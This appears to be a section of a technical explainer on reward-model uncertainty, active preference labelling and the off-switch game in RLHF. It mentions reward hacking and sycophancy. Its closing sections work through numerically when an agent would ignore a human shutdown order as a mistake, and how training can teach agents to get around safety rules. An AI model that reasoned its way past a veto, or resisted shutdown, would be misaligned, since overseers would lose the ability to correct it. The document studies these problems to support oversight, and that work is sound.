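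Developers can detect a shared error with a modest number of human labels. Suppose the ensemble predicts that people will prefer the new policy's answers to the reference policy's 90% of the time, but people prefer them in only 70 of 100 comparisons. The standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The prompts should be sampled at random, because a sample chosen for high disagreement among the models could miss responses on which they are all wrong. This test shows that the ensemble is overconfident on average, but finding out which features it overrates takes many more labels or a careful reading of the responses. The policy can also learn to exploit a different error, so developers have to repeat the test as training continues.

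People can share errors too. The thumbs-up ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery came from users. The proof that scores cannot reveal a shared error also applies to human ratings. If every rater overrates confident answers, their ratings look the same as they would if confident answers were better. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence that does not depend on the raters' impressions, such as a check of the facts in the answers.

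## Using uncertainty to decide when to ask a person

New human labels can correct errors that all the reward models in a set share, but they take a long time to collect. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person about four years of full-time work. A developer can save some of that time by asking people only about the cases where uncertainty estimates suggest the models' scores are least reliable. Similar estimates can determine when to use a slower but better judge during training, and when an AI agent should check with a person before acting.

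### Choosing comparisons by disagreement

Active learning means choosing which examples people label instead of picking them at random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used active learning to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. People compared pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds. The researchers trained three reward predictors, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the three predictions varied most.

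To test whether selecting pairs by disagreement helped, Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs, using labels computed from each task's true score. Gleave and Irving count an improvement from selecting by disagreement in about three quarters of the tasks, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it worsened performance on some. They call their disagreement measure a crude approximation and say the ideal would be to choose each query by the expected value of the information it provides.

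The timing of the labels also mattered. When all the labels came from the start of training, the policy later reached situations that the reward predictor had never learned to score. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played endless volleys.

Gleave and Irving applied active learning to language models, using the Reddit summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. Their reward models had 417 million parameters and could learn from 4,096 of the 92,858 available labels. At each step, they drew 16 random pairs of summaries and selected one. They tried picking the pair whose predicted probability was closest to 50%, the pair on which an ensemble disagreed most, and the pair that a randomly chosen ensemble member scored highest. None of these methods was significantly better than picking at random.

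The first method probably failed because a prediction near 50% often reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which more labels cannot reduce. Ensemble disagreement should avoid this problem, but it also failed. To see why, the researchers trained a reward model on the full dataset and used its predictions to generate new labels, so that they knew the true probability behind every label. They then compared each ensemble's disagreement about a pair with its error on that pair. The rank correlation was about 0.25 for ensembles of three and only 0.36 for an ensemble of 42.

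They suspect the ensemble members were too similar because all started from one pretrained model. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so good calibration does not guarantee that disagreement among members will identify the errors. They also note that the task was narrow and the fixed pool may have contained few especially informative pairs.

### Large savings with a simulated rater

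In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reported a much better result. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 answers, and a selection method chose two to compare. The reward model consisted of ten small networks on top of a frozen copy of Gemini Nano, and a penalty kept each network near its random starting weights.

Their most successful method was double Thompson sampling. It picks one of the ten networks at random and takes the answer that this network scores highest. It then picks networks at random until one of them has a different favourite, and asks for a comparison of the two answers. Another method, infomax, chooses the pair for which the predicted preference varies most across the networks. The difference is clear in an example with four answers and two networks:

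| Answer | Score from network 1 | Score from network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| D | −1.0 | −3.0 |

Network 1 predicts a 12% chance that people prefer C to D, while network 2 predicts 88%. For A over B, the predictions are 62% and 38%. Infomax selects C and D because the predictions differ more for that pair, even though both networks rank them as the two worst answers. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, and the label helps determine which answer is best.

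In the experiments, infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Double Thompson sampling matched the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000 labels, using only about a tenth as many. Part of that improvement came from comparing better answers, which doesn't require an uncertainty estimate. A method that favoured high-scoring answers also beat random pairs, but double Thompson sampling beat that method by a wide margin, so the uncertainty estimate helped too.

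The two language-model experiments differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results:

| | Gleave and Irving | Dwaracherla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Available comparisons | 16 existing pairs at a time | 4,950 possible pairs among 100 new answers |
| Labels | 4,096 from people | Up to 40,000 from a simulated rater |
| Source of uncertainty | Fully fine-tuned copies of one model | Ten small networks on one frozen model |
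| Measure of success | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Win rate of the best of 100 answers |

The measure of success probably matters. Test-set accuracy depends on all kinds of pairs, including pairs of poor answers, and random selection covers these well. Best-of-100 depends mainly on how the reward model ranks the top few answers, and double Thompson sampling concentrates on those. Having more pairs to choose from also gives a selection method more room to help, even if its uncertainty estimate is weak. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

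The simulated rater was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons. Its labels were noisy, and two labels for the same pair would agree only about 62% of the time on average. But it followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which people do not, and it also judged the final answers. The experiment therefore shows how efficiently the method learned the simulated rater's preferences, including any mistakes in them.

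Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested how well their networks predicted several labels together, which helps explain why calibration is not enough. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, without our knowing which. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both, but one toss of the second coin reveals every later toss. Distinguishing the two cases requires testing predictions for several tosses together. The ten networks predicted single labels about as well as an ordinary reward model but did much better on joint predictions, which is evidence that their uncertainty estimates could help identify where a label would be informative.

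### Results since 2025

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) extended this work to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and updated the policy during labelling, instead of only selecting among its answers. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. The 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation, in which a million labels would match the results of a billion.

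The tenfold saving is the combined effect of using uncertainty and several other changes. The ordinary method collected all its comparisons from the starting model, while the new one compared answers from the current policy and updated the reward model after every 64 prompts. The researchers also added a small positive constant to each training signal, because earlier online methods had improved for a while and then collapsed. As in the earlier work, a simulated rater provided the labels and judged the results.

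Other recent experiments found smaller benefits. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested an active selection method for online DPO that chooses prompts by the policy's uncertainty and then filters pairs by the gap in reward. Random selection with the same number of labels was a strong baseline. Answers from the current policy are already varied and relevant, so a selection method has less to improve.

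*LEMUR* (2026) trains agents from the preferences of several teachers. Choosing the most uncertain pairs out of ten times as many candidates gave only a modest gain, and the amount of behaviour each query covered mattered more than the choice of pairs. However, Zhou and Biyik (2026) found in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that better uncertainty estimates reduced the number of labels needed on simulated control tasks. Their method updates a probability distribution over the reward model's weights as each label arrives.

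*ActiveUltraFeedback* matched or exceeded fixed datasets with as little as one sixth of the labels. Its two new methods favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality rather than close calls. Both kinds of pair can be useful, for different purposes. A close call between two good answers helps a reward model to rank them, while a clear contrast gives a policy a strong example of what to do and what to avoid.

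### The person who answers

The value of a label also depends on who provides it, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out. In the earlier model in which each rater's reliability s multiplies the reward gap, the information that one label gives about the gap is

s² · p(1 − p)

where p is the chance that this rater prefers A. For two equally good answers, this is 0.25 for a rater with s = 1 and 0.0625 for one with s = 0.5, so one label from the first rater is worth four from the second. With a gap of 4 points, the order reverses, and the values become 0.018 and 0.026. The reliable rater almost always picks the better answer, which reveals little about how much better it is.

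Some comparisons that a selection method ranks as most informative are hard for people to judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of comparing very bad behaviour with irrelevant behaviour. An algorithm that selects many such comparisons may collect more arbitrary answers than random selection would.

### Optimism for gathering data, pessimism for final training

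Pessimistic training avoids uncertain responses, but a developer who is still collecting labels should often seek them out. In the earlier example, the interval for response A ran from 1.7 to 2.3, and the interval for response B ran from −0.2 to 5.0. A pessimistic rule ranks responses by the lower end of the interval and stays with A, while an optimistic rule ranks them by the upper end and tries B.

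Suppose one of the five models is correct, and each is equally likely to be. Choosing B without asking gives an average reward of 2.4. If the developer could first find out which model is correct, the best choice would be A under the first model and B under the other four, for an average of

(1.8 + 2.0 + 2.5 + 3.0 + 4.0) / 5 = 2.66

The information is worth 0.26 each time the developer can use it. A single comparison would provide only part of this information, but a policy may make similar choices millions of times.

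A mistake does more harm in final training than during data collection. If B is bad and a rater sees it during data collection, it uses up one label, and the next reward model scores B lower. But if final training makes the policy favour B, users receive the bad response repeatedly and no correction follows. Pessimism during data collection can also let errors persist, because a good response that the reward model underrates may never reach a rater.

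*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. In each round, a person compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The algorithm refits the reward to all the comparisons so far, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and adopts the best policy for the resulting reward. The bonus is large for a pair of responses if two reward functions could nearly agree on every past comparison and still differ widely on that pair.

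Their proof shows what optimism achieves. Let r* be the true reward and r an optimistic estimate that is never below it. If π is the best policy for r, and π* is the best policy for r*, then

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ c · E[(r(x, y) − r*(x, y))²]

where J is the true reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference policy, c is a constant, and the average runs over responses y that π writes. The loss therefore depends only on errors about the policy's own responses, and people are about to compare those. Either the policy is already close to the best one, or its responses contain errors that new labels will reduce.

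The guarantee for pessimistic training depended instead on uncertainty about a good policy's responses. That suits a fixed dataset, where a developer cannot collect more labels but can hope that the data covers good responses well.

Wu and colleagues state that the total loss over T rounds grows only like log T times a measure of how complicated the set of reward functions is. That measure can also grow like log T when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The proof assumes that the true reward is in the set. If no function in the set can represent the point at which extra length stops helping, the algorithm cannot learn it by exploring more. Calculating the bonus in every round also takes a lot of computation, and they propose a second algorithm that avoids it.

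According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), another weakness of earlier guarantees for optimistic RLHF is that their bounds grow exponentially with some parameters of the problem, so the algorithms might explore very inefficiently. The paper proposes a way of sampling responses whose bound grows only polynomially.

Optimism is easiest to justify when exploration is harmless, such as when a paid rater reads a bad summary. An agent that can delete files or spend money may do damage while it explores, so a person needs to review the action before the agent takes it.

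### Sending doubtful scores to a better judge

People are too slow to score every response during reinforcement learning, but a strong language model can sometimes take their place. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast reward model with a slower judge that reasons before it answers. Each training signal is a comparison between two responses to the same prompt. The reward model decides the comparisons where its uncertainty is low, and the judge decides the rest. On reward-model benchmarks, this worked considerably better than sending the same number of randomly chosen comparisons to the judge. It also improved the trained policies.

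Suppose the reward model is right on 90% of the comparisons it is confident about, which make up four fifths of the total, and on 55% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 83%. A judge that is right 85% of the time raises this to only 83.4% if it is given a random fifth of the comparisons, but to 89% if it is given the uncertain fifth. The combination is also more accurate than the judge alone, because the reward model is better than the judge on the comparisons that are not sent to the judge.

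Routing works only to the extent that uncertainty predicts error. With a correlation as weak as the one Gleave and Irving measured, many errors would never reach the judge. The confident mistakes described earlier, such as rankings based on misleading comments in a program, would not be sent to the judge either. Where the judge has the same bias as the reward model, routing uses more resources without correcting the resulting errors.

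### Conflicts between the reward model and the policy

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for doubtful scores by comparing the reward model with the policy instead of with other reward models. Their method starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which a higher reward means a higher probability. If the policy before reinforcement learning considers a response very unlikely but the reward model scores it highly, the two conflict. The conflict score for a response is

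| (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r) − (log π₀ − mean of log π₀) / (standard deviation of log π₀) |

with the means and standard deviations taken over a sample of responses to the same prompt. A response whose reward is 2 standard deviations above average and whose log probability is 1.5 below average has a score of 3.5. A second measure, for a whole prompt, compares how the reward model and the policy rank all the sampled responses.

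People then label the responses on which the policy and the reward model disagree most, and the developer retrains the reward model before using it in reinforcement learning. In a safety experiment, one user asked how to hide the disposal of toxic chemicals. The policy gave a harmful answer a low probability, but the reward model gave it a high score of 3.91 because its training data had not included environmental damage.

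In other cases the conflict was useful because the reward model was right. For example, the policy confidently gave advice on grooming trafficking victims, and the reward model, which had learned about this kind of harm, scored it low. The conflict score cannot distinguish between the two kinds of case, so the method sends both to people. The researchers report that the added labels improved alignment on two tasks, even when the original reward model was biased.

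This approach could catch an error that every member of an ensemble shares, as long as the policy does not share it. It misses cases in which the policy favours a harmful response and the reward model also scores it highly. Liu and colleagues consider such agreement low-risk because they assume the starting policy is strong.

The score also depends on length. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a 300-token answer usually has a much lower log probability than a 100-token answer. Long answers with high rewards will therefore tend to look like conflicts. This could help expose a reward model that overrates length, but it would also use up labels on long answers whose high rewards are accurate.

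### The off-switch game

In the methods so far, the developer's training process determines when to ask a person. An agent could also decide for itself, and *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows why it might do so. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot that tries to maximise a person's reward but is unsure what that reward is. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off. The setting is an example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a robot and a person both pursue the person's reward. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of this framework in which the person can only state preferences.

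Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Its average value is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

so acting is slightly better than switching off, which is worth 0. If a well-informed person can veto the action, the agent still gets the +10 when the action is good, and gets 0 instead of −20 when it is bad:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring is worth 6 more than acting. The result is general. If U is the unknown value of the action, deferring gives an average of max(U, 0), which is never less than U and never less than 0. So

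E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

and deferring is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. No rule has to tell the agent to obey. The person's decision contains information about the reward, and the agent defers to get it.

### Objections and replies

**People make mistakes.** If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

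Deferring is still better than acting if e is below 46%, so even a poor supervisor is worth consulting. But if the agent thinks the action is good with probability 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e. A supervisor who is wrong 10% of the time is then not worth consulting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues included such errors in their analysis and found that the agent's incentive to defer depends on the balance between how uncertain it is and how reliable the person is. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue that some disobedience is desirable because an agent that learns what an imperfect person wants can serve that person better than one that follows every order. This argument holds only if the agent has learned the person's preferences correctly.

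**The true reward may be missing from the agent's set of possibilities.** Suppose an agent gives a 99.9% chance that its action is worth +10 and a 0.1% chance that it is worth −20, and believes that the person decides wrongly 5% of the time. The person orders it to stop. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the action is good becomes

(0.999 × 0.05) / (0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.95) = 98.1%

The action still has an average value of about 9.4, so the agent would rather continue. It takes the order to be a mistake. If it treats further orders as independent evidence, the third one is enough to change its choice. But if the agent had given the bad outcome a probability of exactly zero, no number of orders would change its choice.

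In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) constructed cases in which errors in an agent's model of the reward remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. One reply is to give the agent a broader set of possible rewards and reserve some probability for unlisted harms, but it is hard to know when the set is broad enough. Carey prefers shutdown to rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified component, so that it still works when the agent's beliefs are wrong.

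**An agent stops deferring once it has learned enough.** With a perfect supervisor, the advantage of deferring instead of taking an action that seems worthwhile is the probability of harm times its size. At a 30% chance of losing 20 points, this is 6 points. At 1% it is 0.2, and at 0.01% it is 0.002. Waiting for a person always loses some value, so the agent stops asking when it is confident enough that the advantage is smaller than this loss. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

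An agent can be confident about what people want without knowing it, so people still need a veto. Its confidence shows only that its evidence fits one of the rewards it considers. If the people who taught it share a bias, more of their feedback can make it more confident in the wrong reward, and the veto then loses its influence when people need it most. An agent should also never become completely certain, because people's wishes change and new situations arise.

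The result still holds under its assumptions, but these objections show that an off-switch that depends on uncertainty about the reward is too unreliable to be the only one.

### Uncertainty in training and uncertainty in the trained model

The off-switch game requires the agent itself to be uncertain. The reward model penalties described earlier instead use uncertainty from an ensemble during training, which the developer can discard afterward.

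Subtracting one standard deviation gave Response B a reward of 1.11. Another response might get 1.11 from five reward models that agree completely. The training update uses only the final number, so the policy can't learn from it that one response is risky and the other merely mediocre. A policy trained on penalised scores may therefore avoid B without being unsure about it, expressing doubt to a user, or asking before acting.

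Developers who want a model to ask a person before acting have to reward it for asking, but the usual practice of maximizing average reward can discourage this. *TAP* (2026) studies agents in settings where acting directly is harmful about 10% of the time. Checking first almost always prevents the harm, but it adds unnecessary steps in the other 90% of cases.

If acting directly is safe 90% of the time, earning 1 point when it is safe and −2 when it is not, it averages 0.7 points. Ordinary training therefore favours it over checking, which always earns 0.6. On all three of the paper's benchmarks, the agent earned a higher average reward in episodes where it acted directly than in those where it checked, even though it had acted directly in every harmful episode. On one benchmark, agents avoided harm in only 8% to 21% of the risky episodes before this training began.

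Giving more weight to the worst outcomes would reverse the preference in the example from acting to checking, since the worst result is −2 for acting and 0.6 for checking. An agent trained this way might learn a general habit of checking without being able to estimate its own uncertainty. That habit could be enough in familiar situations but might not carry over to a new kind of risk.

Penalties for unsafe behaviour have a related limit. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that when monitoring is imperfect, optimising reward can teach agents to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around. Developers therefore have to test the trained model itself by giving it decisions on which it should consult someone and counting how often it does.
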